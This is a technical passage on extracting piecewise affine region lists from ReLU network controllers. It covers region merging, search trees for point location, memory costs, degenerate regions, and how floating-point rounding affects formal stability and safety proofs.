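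The polyhedra can also overlap, as long as they have the same law. Geyer, Torrisi and Morari (2008), in *Optimal complexity reduction of polyhedral piecewise affine systems*, turn merging with overlaps into the circuit-design problem of finding the shortest logical formula with a given truth table. Each hyperplane becomes a true-or-false variable. In the table above, the law $-x_2$ holds wherever the second or third entry is a minus, which gives the overlapping half-planes $x_2 \le 0$ and $x_2 \le x_1$ with one inequality each. The strings $-+-$ and $+-+$ belong to no cell, so the formula can be true or false for them, which allows it to be shorter. Overlap can also reduce the number of polyhedra. For example, a cross needs three disjoint rectangles but only two overlapping ones. Geyer (2005), in *Low Complexity Model Predictive Control in Power Electronics and Power Systems*, writes that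 circuit-design tools often handle hundreds or thousands of variables. He included both merging algorithms in the free MATLAB toolbox MPT.

In the 2004 example, a controller for two states had 252 regions but only 19 different control laws, and merging reduced the regions to 39. Before merging, the method extended the facets, which produced 135 lines and 5,200 cells. The calculation took 4.5 minutes on a desktop computer of the time, and more than half of that was spent finding the cells. The 2008 paper reports reductions of up to a factor of ten across three examples, one of them industrial.

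With more states, the main obstacle is the number of cells. In general position, 135 lines divide a plane into 9,181 cells, but 135 hyperplanes divide a four-dimensional space into 13.6 million. ReLU networks with several layers add more hyperplanes, because a deeper neuron has a different one in every region of the earlier layers that its boundary crosses, and each has to be extended across the whole space.

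Geyer and colleagues describe a variant for this kind of nested structure that needs less computation and merges regions only within each parent region. For a ReLU network, the parents are the regions of the earlier layers, and the signs are the activation pattern of the next layer. The variant can miss merges across parents. In network B, the boundary at $x = 0$ comes from the first layer, so the two middle intervals have different parents and remain separate. The full method joins them if the program first removes duplicate hyperplanes. Otherwise the boundary at zero counts twice, once for $a_1$ and once for $a_2$, so the sign strings of the two intervals differ in two entries.

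### What merging gains on trained networks

The reductions above come from control laws that repeat the same formula in many regions. A trained network with a continuous output usually does not repeat formulas this way. With one hidden layer, $s$ is the neuron's output weight, which training almost never makes exactly zero. When $s$ is nonzero for every neuron, the formula changes across every boundary, so no two neighbouring regions can merge.

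In a deeper network with generic weights, $s$ is zero only if every path from the neuron to the output passes through a neuron that is off. This usually requires a whole later layer to be off. As a rough guide, if each neuron in a layer were off in half of the regions, independently of the others, a layer of 4 neurons would be entirely off in one region out of 16, and a layer of 16 neurons in one out of 65,536. This agrees with Hanin and Rolnick's result that generic networks have nearly as many pieces as regions. Before testing any unions, one can compute $s$ at every facet, which takes only a few matrix products. If $s$ is never zero and no boundaries coincide, there are no regions to merge exactly.

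Saturated outputs are the most useful exception. Suppose a large network computes $v$ and two final neurons clip it to $[-1, 1]$, as in network A. Wherever $v > 1$, the switches of earlier neurons do not affect the output, so all regions there have the law $u = 1$, though their union need not be convex. Merging can therefore greatly reduce the number of regions for a controller that spends most of its operating range at full force. A tanh output never reaches its limits, so it does not produce such constant regions.

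One can also leave out saturated regions instead of merging them. *Accelerating MPC by online detection* mentions earlier work that replaces them with simple functions. In the running example, the controller can store $u = -0.7x$ for all states and clip the result. This saves memory at runtime, but a proof still has to distinguish the three cases.

Neurons that are always off have no boundaries of their own. If an earlier neuron feeds only these neurons, its switching doesn't affect the network's output, so its boundaries are redundant. The same is true if pruning sets all of a neuron's outgoing weights to zero. Deleting neurons that don't affect the output before extraction is simpler than merging their regions afterwards.

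If regions that share a law cannot merge, the program can still store the law once and have each region refer to it. Karg and Lucia assume this in their memory estimate for explicit MPC and count only the distinct laws.

### Merging by action

For a controller that chooses from a few actions, only the chosen action matters, so all regions with the same action can be merged, even if their affine scores differ everywhere. The tree in the one-neuron example of Chang and colleagues has two leaves with action 1 because their construction rules contain no merging step. These leaves are not siblings, so deleting a test whose outcomes agree would remove neither. Merging their regions gives a single test, $x_1 > 0.001$. Their formula for the tree already has this short form, whereas the formula for the network needs an additional variable for the hidden neuron.

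Merging can greatly reduce the number of regions. Suppose a controller with two inputs, two actions and one hidden layer of 32 neurons has 529 regions, and the curve where the two action scores are equal runs once across the domain, passing through 33 of them. The curve splits each of those 33 regions in two, so the tree has 562 leaves. The curve has 32 bends, each of which makes an inward corner on one side. A polygon with $r$ inward corners can always be cut into at most $r + 1$ convex parts, so the two sides together need at most 34 parts.

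The gain shrinks as the boundary between actions becomes more complicated. Chang and colleagues plotted the action regions of several MountainCar controllers, and deeper networks had more complex regions. *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues, 2023) applies the argmax directly to the decision structure, so the leaves hold classes instead of affine functions and more subtrees can be identical.

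### Merging laws that are nearly equal

Holaza and colleagues (2014) list merging identical laws among the reductions that keep an MPC law optimal, but such exact merging often achieves little on trained networks. An alternative is to merge laws that differ only slightly, though this changes the control law. Geyer and colleagues (2008) offer a reduction of this kind with an adjustable error.

MATLAB's *simplify* command has a lossless and a lossy mode. The lossless mode, which is the default, merges regions that have identical gains and a convex union. The lossy mode chooses which regions to keep by the radius of the largest ball inside each one. For a state outside all remaining regions, MATLAB uses the law of the region whose limits the state violates least. Removing the two slivers of network A on the domain $[-1.43, 1.43]$ with the lossy mode leaves the same single law as the bias shift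 described earlier.

If the simplified controller runs on the plant, a proof can refer to it directly. Christophersen, Zeilinger and colleagues (2007), in *Controller Complexity Reduction for Piecewise Affine Systems Through Safe Region Elimination*, simplify MPC laws such that the closed loop stays stable, the constraints can always be satisfied, and the loss of performance has a known limit. But if the original network keeps running and the list serves only for the proof, the proof needs a bound on the difference between them. Suppose the program replaces the laws $C_k x + d_k$ on regions $P_k$ by a single law $Cx + d$. The bound is

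$$\varepsilon = \max_k\, \max_{x \in P_k}\, \lVert (C - C_k)x + d - d_k \rVert_\infty.$$

On a bounded region, two linear programs per control input find this maximum. Comparing only the coefficients is not enough, because a difference of 0.01 in $C$ changes the output by 10 at $x = 1000$. Averaging the error over sampled states is not enough either. The merging program also has to compare the final law with every original law, because small differences between neighbours can add up. If three regions in a row have slopes of $-0.70$, $-0.69$ and $-0.68$, neighbouring slopes differ by 0.01, but the outer two differ by 0.02.

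For a linear plant, the true closed loop then satisfies

$$x^+ = (A + BC)x + Bd + Bw, \qquad \lVert w \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

and a safety proof must hold for every such $w$. Where the closed loop is contracting, the effect stays small. Where it expands, errors build up. With the growth factor of 1.2 in the outer regions of the running example, an error of 0.0071 at every step can move the state by 0.19 after ten steps.

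A constant bound is also too weak to prove convergence to the equilibrium. Suppose training gives network B the laws $-0.70x$ for $-10/7 \le x \le 0$ and $-0.69x$ for $0 \le x \le 10/7$, and the program merges them into $-0.695x$. Then $\varepsilon = 0.005 \cdot 10/7 \approx 0.0071$ and $x^+ = 0.505x + w$. The bound $|w| \le \varepsilon$ proves only that the state approaches the interval $|x| \le 0.0071/0.495 \approx 0.0144$, although the true state shrinks to 0.50 or 0.51 of its value at every step. The bound $|w| \le 0.005\,|x|$, which also holds here, gives $|x^+| \le 0.51\,|x|$ and proves convergence. Alternatively, the program can leave the regions around the equilibrium unmerged.

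With discrete actions, an output error cannot be small. Moving a boundary slightly gives the wrong action to the states between the old boundary and the new one, so the proof has to allow both actions in that strip.

### What merging can cost the verifier

Most verification steps rely on linear programs over one polyhedron at a time. Storing a non-convex union as a single entry forces the verifier to divide it again or add binary variables to choose between its parts. Replacing the union with its envelope would be wrong. In the two-state example, the envelope is the whole plane, and the law $-x_2$ does not hold everywhere on it.

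Overlapping polyhedra are harmless when a controller looks up a single state, because all the polyhedra that contain it give the same control input. But a verifier that follows sets of states processes the part shared by two polyhedra twice. If a set lies inside such an overlap at every step, ten steps produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ copies of the same result unless the verifier detects the duplicates. Disjoint polyhedra avoid this duplication, even if the list is longer. Overlaps also break the volume and facet checks for region lists, so those checks should come before merging.

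The unmerged list and its activation patterns are also worth keeping, because retraining the output layer of network B can give the two middle intervals different affine functions, and the merged list lacks the boundary between them.

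## Finding the active region at run time

At every time step, a controller that runs from a region list must find the region that contains the measured state (the *point-location* problem) before it can apply that region's law. *Efficient evaluation of piecewise control laws* notes that the speed of this search limits how often the controller can sample the plant.

The simplest method is *sequential search*, which checks the listed regions in order until it finds one whose inequalities all hold. For network B at $x = 2$, with the four regions listed from left to right, the search tests $x \le -10/7$, then $x \ge -10/7$ and $x \le 0$, then $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 10/7$, and finally $x \ge 10/7$, six comparisons in total. Sequential search is good enough for short lists. *Embedded Model Predictive Controller on Low-Cost Low-End Microcontroller for Electrical Drives* (2021) uses it for a motor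 controller with 13 regions.

In the worst case, the state lies in the last region and the program may have to test nearly every inequality in the list. Trying the previous region and its neighbours first usually shortens the search. But Tøndel, Johansen and Bemporad (2002), in *Evaluation of Piecewise Affine Control via Binary Search Tree*, point out that this may not improve the worst case, because a disturbance or a new setpoint can move the state far between two samples.

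### Building a search tree

Tøndel and colleagues compute a binary *search tree* in advance. Each inner node tests which side of a hyperplane the state is on, and each leaf holds an affine law. The hyperplanes come from the region boundaries.

During construction, each node has a set of regions that could still contain the state. For each hyperplane, the program counts the distinct laws that remain on each side and takes the larger count. It picks the hyperplane with the smallest such count. A node becomes a leaf once all its remaining regions share one law, even if there are several regions.

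The two-state function $\max(-x_2, \min(0, -x_1))$ from earlier sections shows how the choice works. Four polyhedra describe it:

| Polyhedron | Law |
|---|---|
| $x_1 \le 0,\; x_2 \ge 0$ | $0$ |
| $x_1 \le 0,\; x_2 \le 0$ | $-x_2$ |
| $x_1 \ge 0,\; x_2 \le x_1$ | $-x_2$ |
| $x_1 \ge 0,\; x_2 \ge x_1$ | $-x_1$ |

A root test at $x_1 = 0$ leaves two possible laws on each side, so one more test identifies the law. A root test at $x_2 = 0$ leaves only the law $-x_2$ below the line but all three laws above it, so some states need three tests.

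The line $x_2 = 0$ also cuts through the third polyhedron, which contains both $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$. The program therefore has to keep this polyhedron as a candidate on both sides, and its law ends up at two leaves. Such duplicates make a search tree larger than one with a single leaf per region, and each level rules out fewer candidates.

To find the cuts, the program first records, for each hyperplane, which regions have a part on each side. A region that the hyperplane cuts is listed on both sides. At a given node, an earlier test may already have excluded one of the two parts, so the program solves two LPs per affected region to check whether both are still possible.

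If every test leaves at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the candidates on either side, a tree for $R$ regions has a depth of at most about

$$D = \left\lceil \frac{\ln R}{\ln (1/\alpha)} \right\rceil.$$

Searching 10,000 regions takes 14 tests with perfect halving ($\alpha = 1/2$) and 23 with $\alpha = 2/3$. But for $\alpha = 2/3$, the number of nodes in a full tree of that depth grows roughly like $R^{1.7}$. Tøndel and colleagues note that real trees are usually far from full and that regions with equal laws make them smaller still.

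For $n$ states, $q$ control inputs and a tree of depth $D$, one evaluation takes at most $(2n+1)D + 2nq$ arithmetic operations. In Tøndel and colleagues' first example, an MPC law with 213 regions, the tree has depth 12 and needs at most 116 operations, compared with 20,668 for sequential search through a list of regions. The tree stores 1,615 numbers and 2,945 pointers, while the list stores 9,740 numbers. For a traction controller with five states, the worst case fell from 68,834 operations to 156. Tøndel and colleagues concede that merging regions would have improved the list too, but merging could hardly close gaps this large.

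They also compare a method by Borrelli and colleagues, which needs 3,489 operations for the 213 regions but stores only 1,065 numbers. The method uses the optimal cost of the MPC problem as a function of the state. A trained network does not provide such a function, so the method does not apply to converted networks.

### The cost of construction

The drawback of the search tree is the computation needed to build it before the controller runs. The original algorithm solves two LPs for every pair of a region and a hyperplane (Bayat, Johansen and Jalali, 2011, *Flexible Piecewise Function Evaluation Methods With Application to Explicit Model Predictive Control*). If the corners of the regions are known, simple arithmetic can replace these LPs, but finding the corners takes a lot of computation when there are many states. Karg and Lucia left search trees out of their comparison because the toolbox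 they used could not build them for horizons of three or more. At a horizon of two, the tree for their pendulum saved 21.9 percent of the memory.

More recent results are much better. Silva and Silvestre (2026), in *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances*, built a tree for an MPC law with six states, three control inputs and 131,131 regions. Solving the MPC problem and building the tree together took 707 seconds on a desktop computer. The tree has at most 21 levels. A tree that halved the number of remaining regions at every level would need 18 to reach a single region. On the same computer, one evaluation takes 291 operations and 86 nanoseconds on average.

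Silva and Silvestre give the size of the stored law as 10.5 megabytes. Storing 131,131 laws with 21 single-precision numbers each takes almost exactly that much space, so the figure seems to leave out most of the tests and pointers.

Bayat and colleagues reduce the construction work with a *truncated* tree, which stops splitting as soon as a sequential search through the remaining candidates fits into the available computing time. Another version tests only one state variable at a time, so each test is a single comparison without multiplications. The program takes the thresholds from the smallest axis-parallel box around each region, so it can sort regions by comparing numbers instead of solving LPs. These thresholds rarely coincide with slanted boundaries, so this tree depends on the search at its leaves to stay exact.

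Fuchs, Jones and Morari (2010), in *Optimal decision trees for point location in polytopic data sets*, instead spend more effort on each test. According to Karg and Lucia, the method computes arbitrary hyperplanes, not only region boundaries, to balance the tree and minimise its depth. Fuchs, Axehill and Morari (2010), in *On the choice of the linear decision functions for point location*, don't use a tree. They project each region onto a chosen direction to get an interval, and look up which intervals contain the projected state. They must then search the regions those intervals came from.

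Bayat and colleagues also describe a method based on hash tables. For each state variable separately, it finds the candidate regions in constant time, then intersects these sets and searches the remaining regions. The method also handles discontinuous control laws and overlapping regions, so it can be used on lists that a merging program has shortened by allowing overlaps.

Every tree returns a law for every state, including states outside the domain of the conversion. Sequential search detects such a state because no region contains it. A tree needs either extra tests for the limits of the domain or a proof that the closed loop never leaves the domain.

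### Why the unfolded tree is usually deeper

An unfolded tree also gives the law for a given state, but its tests must follow the order of the network's layers. A second-layer test cannot come first, even if it would divide the regions well. The advantage is that no test splits a region, and each region has exactly one leaf.

On network B, the two kinds of tree hardly differ once the unfolded tree is pruned. Each of the three boundaries leaves at most two laws on either side, so Tøndel and colleagues' main criterion gives a tie. Their tie-break, which also balances the number of regions, selects $x = 0$. The resulting tree has three tests, with at most two on any path, as does the pruned unfolded tree. Their construction can also ignore boundaries between regions with the same law, which removes the test at $x = 0$ and leaves only the tests at $-10/7$ and $10/7$, with three leaves. Without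 pruning, the unfolded tree tests all four neurons for every state.

For larger networks, the unfolded tree can need many more tests than a search tree. Suppose a controller with one state has a single hidden layer of 31 neurons that switch at $x = 1, 2, \dots, 31$. Unfolding in this order tests $x > 1$, then $x > 2$ and so on, so a state above 31 passes through 31 tests. A search tree starts in the middle and finds any of the 32 intervals in five tests. An unfolding program could use the same order within one layer, but it cannot test a neuron before those in earlier layers.

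Testing neurons in layer order can be optimal. In the tent map with ten layers, each layer has one neuron that switches inside the domain, and its test halves every remaining interval. The unfolded tree therefore finds one of 1,024 intervals in ten tests, and no search tree can guarantee fewer. In general, the depth of a pruned unfolded tree is at least the logarithm of the number of regions and at most the number of neurons.

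Chang and colleagues measured how long networks and their unfolded trees take to choose an action. The trees took longer with more layers, as expected if each added layer lengthens the paths. A forward pass through the network also takes longer with more layers, so this finding alone does not show which form is faster.

### Multiplications and memory

As an example, a controller with four inputs, two hidden layers of 16 neurons and one output has 369 weights and biases, and a forward pass takes $4 \cdot 16 + 16 \cdot 16 + 16 = 336$ multiplications. We assume it has 42,243 regions, the average that Gaines and Bi counted in trained networks with these hidden layers. Because the controller has four inputs, each test or law has five numbers and takes four multiplications to evaluate.

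| Form | Multiplications, worst case | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Region list, sequential search | about 1.35 million | about 1.9 million |
| Search tree | 68 with perfect halving, 112 with $\alpha = 2/3$ | at least 422,425 |
| Unfolded tree, pruned | up to 132 | 422,425 |
| Network, forward pass | 336 | 369 |

The row for the list assumes eight inequalities per region, and the rows for the trees assume that all laws differ and that each node stores its own test. Pointers need additional storage. At four bytes per number, the network takes 1.5 kilobytes and each tree takes at least 1.7 megabytes.

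Both trees therefore save multiplications but need more than a thousand times as much memory. With four hidden layers of 16 neurons, the forward pass rises to 848 multiplications. A search tree with $\alpha = 2/3$ needs 136 but takes up about 25 megabytes.

The two trees also differ in how long they take to build. In the two-layer controller, each second-layer neuron can have a different hyperplane in each of up to 2,517 first-layer regions, which gives up to 40,288 hyperplanes in total. The original search-tree algorithm would solve up to 3.4 billion LPs, while unfolding would solve at most 2.7 million.

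The tree saves multiplications in the deeper layers. A second-layer neuron has 16 incoming weights in the network, but its test in the tree has only four effective weights, one for each input. A network with a single hidden layer doesn't offer this advantage. For 12 inputs and 32 neurons, the forward pass takes 416 multiplications and a tree takes between 360 and 396 in the worst case, but the tree would have about 462 million leaves. With 12 inputs and only eight neurons, the network also needs fewer multiplications than the tree, 104 against 108.

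The number of multiplications is also an incomplete measure of running time. A processor with vector instructions can compute many neurons of a layer at once, whereas the tests along a tree path must run one after another. If the tree does not fit into fast memory, fetching the next node can take longer than evaluating it. The forward pass also has a fixed number of operations, so its worst-case time is easy to establish.

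### Which form to run

For most trained controllers, memory determines the choice between a forward pass and a tree search. The working memory of Karg and Lucia's microcontroller could hold the weights of the two-layer network but not a fiftieth of either tree. The forward pass is slower, but this is rarely a problem. On that device, their pendulum network took less than 4 of the 100 milliseconds between samples.

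If the tree is used only for proofs, as in Chang and colleagues' work, it can be as large as the verification computer can handle and doesn't need a fast search structure. But the proof is then about the tree, while the plant runs the network, so one has to check that their computed outputs agree.

A tree is a sensible choice for the running controller if the law has few pieces. Network A has seven weights and biases, and its search tree has eight numbers (two thresholds and two numbers for each of three laws), so they are about the same size. Evaluating the tree takes one multiplication. A tree is also sensible for explicit MPC, where the region list already exists and a network would first have to be constructed or trained.

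A program that runs the network can still use stored information about the regions. The forward pass computes every pre-activation, so it gives the activation pattern with no extra computation. The program can use the pattern as a hash table key to look up whatever it needs for that region, such as the gain $C$ for a monitoring system. This single lookup replaces the geometric search, and the table only has to contain the regions for which such information is useful.

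## Rounding errors and degenerate regions

A conversion that is exact in real arithmetic can go wrong on a computer. Rounding during extraction can make the conversion miss regions or add ones that do not exist. The network also runs in rounded arithmetic, so the program on the controller computes a slightly different function from the one the conversion describes.

### A region without width

In Network B's fifth pattern, 0010, both first-layer neurons are off, so the first two inequalities are $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 0$, which only the state $x = 0$ satisfies. An LP that only tests whether some state satisfies all the inequalities finds that state, so the extraction program keeps a fifth region. If the program also uses closed inequalities for neurons that are on, $x = 0$ satisfies the pattern 1110 as well, and the program adds a sixth entry to the list.

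The surplus entries have the laws $u = 0$ (for 0010) and $u = -1.4x$ (for 1110, where $a_1 - a_2 = 2v$). Both give the correct output at $x = 0$, so comparing outputs reveals no error, but they can still make a stability proof fail. With $u = 0$, the closed loop is $x^+ = 1.2x$, so the state grows. A verifier that requires every law at the equilibrium to be contracting would therefore reject the controller, even though it halves the state at each step.

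The largest-ball test removes both entries. For 0010 it requires $-x + r \le 0$ and $x + r \le 0$. Adding the two gives $r \le 0$, so the ball has no positive radius and the program drops the pattern. As published, García Soto and Prabhakar's algorithm cuts each polyhedron into two closed halves and keeps every nonempty part. It therefore keeps flat parts too, although their definition of a partition requires disjoint polyhedra.

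### Degenerate cases and missed regions

Zero-width regions are one symptom of weights in special position. These are the main cases:

| Case | How it shows | Risk when moving from neighbour to neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Dead neuron that receives only zeros | its inequality has no $x$ in it, such as $0 \le 0$ | it may have to switch at a facet that it does not define |
| Coinciding boundaries | two neurons give the same inequality, up to scale | flipping only one gives a pattern without an interior |
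| Parallel boundaries close together | a long, thin region lies between them | rejecting the thin region cuts off everything behind it |
| More than $n$ boundaries through one point | too many pre-activations are zero at a corner | a search that starts there has no usable pattern |
| Facet shared by more than two regions | the regions on one side do not line up with those on the other | crossing the facet once finds only one neighbour |

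Gaines and Bi exclude the middle three cases by assuming that at most $n$ boundaries meet at a point and that no two boundary pieces are exactly parallel. These assumptions hold for all weights except a set of measure zero, but some controllers violate them by design. A clipping layer has parallel boundaries, and in a network without biases all first-layer boundaries pass through the origin.

Their search flips exactly one neuron per facet. Suppose such a search starts at $x = 1$ in network B. When it tests the inequality $x \ge 0$ from either $a_1$ or $a_2$, the identical inequality from the other neuron still applies. Neither test finds a state below zero, so the search ends with two of the four regions.

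Vincent and Schwager describe such cases as common in practice, and their rule for crossing a facet covers both coinciding boundaries and inequalities of the form $0 \le 0$. The rule can leave all other neurons unchanged because their pre-activations are continuous and nonzero inside the facet, so they keep their sign just beyond it. If a neuron's inequality is $0 \le 0$ on the far side, the algorithm always sets the neuron to off. The neuron's pre-activation is zero throughout that region, so it outputs zero whether the pattern has it on or off. Without a fixed rule, the algorithm could therefore record the same region under two patterns in its list of visited patterns.

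The algorithm also assumes that each facet leads to one neighbour. The unmerged regions of a ReLU network satisfy this because pre-activations are continuous. If a deeper neuron's pre-activation changes sign along a facet, it does so at the same place on both sides, so the neuron's boundary continues across the facet. Merging regions can break the assumption. In the two-state example, merging produced the half-plane $x_2 \le 0$, whose only facet borders the region with the law $0$ on the left and the wedge $0 \le x_2 \le x_1$ on the right. A program that searches a merged list, or an explicit MPC partition with the same defect, has to look for several neighbours per facet.

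Suppose two parallel boundaries lie $10^{-9}$ apart and run across the whole domain. Splitting the domain neuron by neuron loses at most the thin region between them, but marching can lose half the domain, because every route to the other side passes through that region. To prevent this, the program can cross a rejected region without listing it, or restart from random states outside every listed region.

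### What solver tolerances do

A floating-point LP solver accepts an inequality that is violated by less than a tolerance, often between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-6}$. The computed radius of a flat region may therefore be slightly positive, so the extraction program must discard regions whose radius is below some threshold. Any threshold that reliably removes flat regions also removes some real ones. On the domain $[-1.43, 1.43]$, the outer regions of network A are 0.0014 wide, so the largest ball in each has a radius of 0.0007. A threshold of 0.001 removes both regions and leaves gaps at the ends of the domain.

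Filling a gap with the neighbour's law can introduce an error, but it is easy to bound. Suppose every state in the gap is within a distance $\delta$ of the neighbouring region. If the neighbour's law has gain $C$ and the network's output changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the law and the network's output differ by at most $(\lVert C \rVert + K)\,\delta$ in the gap. In network A, $K = 0$ inside the outer regions, so the error is at most $0.7 \cdot 0.00143 \approx 0.001$.

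Gaps and overlaps also arise when a program computes a shared boundary separately for each region. If it stores $x \le 1.428571$ for one region and $x \ge 1.428572$ for the next, states between the two values belong to neither. Storing each hyperplane once and using it for both regions prevents this. A decision tree has no such gaps because each test sends a state to one of two branches.

The most dangerous error is removing a non-redundant inequality, because the region then extends into its neighbour, where its affine map is wrong. Poor scaling makes this more likely. The inequality $10^{-8}x \le 10^{-8}$ means $x \le 1$, but with a tolerance of $10^{-7}$ a solver accepts any $x$ up to 11. Scaling each inequality so that its coefficient vector has unit length removes this problem.

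Duplicates left in the list also cause wrong removals. In the region of network B that contains $x = 1$, both copies of $x \ge 0$ would look redundant, along with $x \ge -10/7$, and deleting all three would extend the law $u = -0.7x$ to every negative state. After removing duplicates, Vincent and Schwager delete redundant inequalities one at a time, so each later test uses the shortened list. Gaines and Bi keep the tested inequality in the LP but move it outwards by one unit, which reduces errors from limited precision. When a result is within the tolerance, it is safer to keep the inequality, because a missing inequality can invalidate a proof, while a superfluous one adds computing time.

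### Exact arithmetic, checked solutions and intervals

Every floating-point weight is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. Computing the laws recursively and solving the LPs require only addition, multiplication, division and comparison, so a program can do both on fractions without rounding. The Parma Polyhedra Library, which García Soto and Prabhakar use, stores polyhedra with integer coefficients of any size. The largest-ball test uses vector lengths, which are usually irrational, so an exact version instead maximises a common slack $t$ in $a_i^\top x + t \le b_i$. The maximum is positive exactly when the region has an interior. For the pattern 0010 it is exactly zero, so the program needs no threshold.

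Exact fractions, however, get longer with every operation. Single-precision weights have 24 significant bits, so a product of one weight from each of four layers can need 96 bits, and solving an LP lengthens the numbers further. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) compares exact fractions with double precision plus a tracked error bound on a related task, bounding how far weight matrices can stretch a vector. The exact version was slower by orders of magnitude.

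Exact arithmetic also describes the stored weights, which may differ from the intended ones. Suppose a neuron receives the state through three paths with weights 0.1, 0.2 and $-0.3$, which should cancel. Double precision gives a sum of $5.6 \times 10^{-17}$, and scaling this to unit length makes it look like a genuine boundary. Exact arithmetic on the stored values gives $2.8 \times 10^{-17}$, which is also nonzero, so the stored network does have a boundary that its designer did not intend.

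A method that needs less computation lets an ordinary solver find the answer and uses exact arithmetic only to check it. Proving that a region $Ax \le b$ is empty requires multipliers $y \ge 0$ with $y^\top A = 0$ and $y^\top b < 0$. For the impossible pattern 01 of network A, the inequalities are $-0.7x \le -1$ and $0.7x \le -1$. With both multipliers equal to 1, they add up to $0 \le -2$, which is false. One point that strictly satisfies all the inequalities proves that a region has an interior.

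With rounded multipliers $y$, the remainder $s = y^\top A$ is often small but nonzero. On a bounded domain with $|x_i| \le X_i$, the region is still empty if $y^\top b < -\sum_i |s_i| X_i$. Checking this takes little more computation than one matrix-vector product. The check cannot identify flat regions, which are nonempty but have no interior, so the program has to solve those few cases exactly.

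Outward rounding replaces every number with an interval that certainly contains it, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. The intervals widen as operations accumulate, which *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) calls the *wrapping effect*. For one trajectory of a thousand steps, the proof needed numbers with at least 163 bits of precision, compared with 53 in double precision. In a region list, intervals turn each boundary into a narrow strip, and a safe program assigns the strip to both neighbours, so the regions overlap but leave no gaps.

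### The network on paper and the program that runs

None of these remedies changes the program on the controller. The number 0.7 has no finite binary expansion, so a single-precision controller stores it as 0.699999988. This rounding moves network A's boundary at $10/7$ outwards by about $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$. An exact conversion should therefore start from the stored weights.

Rounding during the calculation can also prevent convergence. Take $x = 4 \times 10^{-8}$, where $v = -2.8 \times 10^{-8}$. In single precision the largest number below 1 is $1 - 2^{-24}$, or about $1 - 6 \times 10^{-8}$. The sum $v + 1$ is closer to 1, so the computer stores 1 and the output is $u = 1 - 0 - 1 = 0$. The state then grows by a fifth, to $4.8 \times 10^{-8}$. Now the sum rounds down, $u$ is about $-6 \times 10^{-8}$, and the state jumps to $-2 \times 10^{-9}$, from where it grows again. It stays within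 about $10^{-7}$ of zero but never converges, although in exact arithmetic the network would halve it at every step. The converted law $u = -0.7x$, computed directly, has an error proportional to $x$ and does converge until the numbers become too small to represent. A proof of convergence for the converted form therefore does not hold for the original network in single precision.

The order of summation also matters. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$. Evaluated from left to right in double precision with rounding down, it gives 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. The libraries and hardware that run a network determine the order, and parallel processors may change it from one run to the next.

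Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that such errors can invalidate guarantees proved over the real numbers. According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori and colleagues (2021) found that rounding inside the verifier, particularly in its mixed-integer solver, can also produce a wrong proof. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would fix the second problem but not the first.

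Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds computed in one order of summation can miss outputs that another order produces. Sorting the terms by size does not generally give the extreme result, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. They conclude that bounds hold if the verifier follows the precision, rounding and order of the deployed program. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative suited to small controllers, because integer sums do not depend on the order unless they overflow.

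Murray's bound uses the sum of the absolute values of the terms, which is the same in any order, so it covers every way of adding up a dot product without a search for the worst order. The two results are compatible because Szász and colleagues analyse intervals that track one particular calculation, while Murray adds a margin large enough for all of them. On three image classifiers with ordinary training, Murray found false guarantees only for input changes of about two millionths or less. When the weights were chosen to amplify rounding, false guarantees appeared at the usual test sizes, with almost the same accuracy. For a controller without such weights, the rounding error is therefore likely to be small, but a proof still needs a numerical bound on it.

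### Adding the rounding error to the proof

Let $\rho$ be the largest relative error of one rounded operation, which is $2^{-24}$ in single precision. *TAO* (2025) derives the standard bound for sums. Each addition multiplies the running total by a factor between $1 - \rho$ and $1 + \rho$, and the product of $m$ such factors differs from 1 by at most $m\rho/(1 - m\rho)$. The paper also gives a tighter bound that assumes independent errors with mean zero, but this bound holds only with high probability, so it does not suit a proof.

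Murray carries the error through the layers. Let $r_i$ bound the length of the layer output $z_i$, and let $D_i$ bound the distance between the real and the computed output. For a layer with $n_i$ inputs,

$$r_i = \lVert W_i \rVert\, r_{i-1} + \lVert b_i \rVert,$$

$$D_i = \big(\lVert W_i \rVert + \kappa_i \lVert\, |W_i|\, \rVert\big)\, D_{i-1} + \kappa_i \lVert\, |W_i|\, \rVert\, r_{i-1} + \rho\, \lVert b_i \rVert, \qquad \kappa_i \approx (n_i + 1)\rho.$$

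Here $\lVert W \rVert$ is the largest factor by which $W$ stretches a vector, and $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the entries. A tiny extra term for numbers close to zero is left out. The real and the computed network need not have the same activation pattern, because a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. The procedure is then:

1. Convert the network from its stored weights.
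2. Set $r_0$ to the largest length of a state in the domain and $D_0$ to zero, or to the rounding error of the input if the state itself has to be rounded.
3. Compute $r_i$ and $D_i$ layer by layer, and check that no intermediate result can exceed the largest number of the format.
4. Replace $u = Cx + d$ by $u = Cx + d + e$ with $\lVert e \rVert \le D_L$, and prove the property for every such $e$.

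For network A on $[-2, 2]$, $r_0 = 2$ and $D_0 = 0$. The first layer gives $D_1 \approx 5.4\rho$ and $r_1 \approx 3.4$, and the output layer gives $D_2 \approx 23\rho$. In the middle region the closed loop is $x^+ = 0.5x + e$, so the state approaches an interval of half-width $2D_2$:

| Format | $\rho$ | Bound on the output error | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision | $2^{-11}$ | 0.011 | 0.022 |
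| Single precision | $2^{-24}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Double precision | $2^{-53}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{-15}$ | $5.1 \times 10^{-15}$ |

In single precision the interval is more than twenty times wider than the state's actual range, because the bound adds up worst cases that do not occur together. Murray found that in half precision the accumulated bound became too large to be useful even for his networks. The method also requires activation functions that the computer evaluates without rounding, which rules out tanh but not ReLU.

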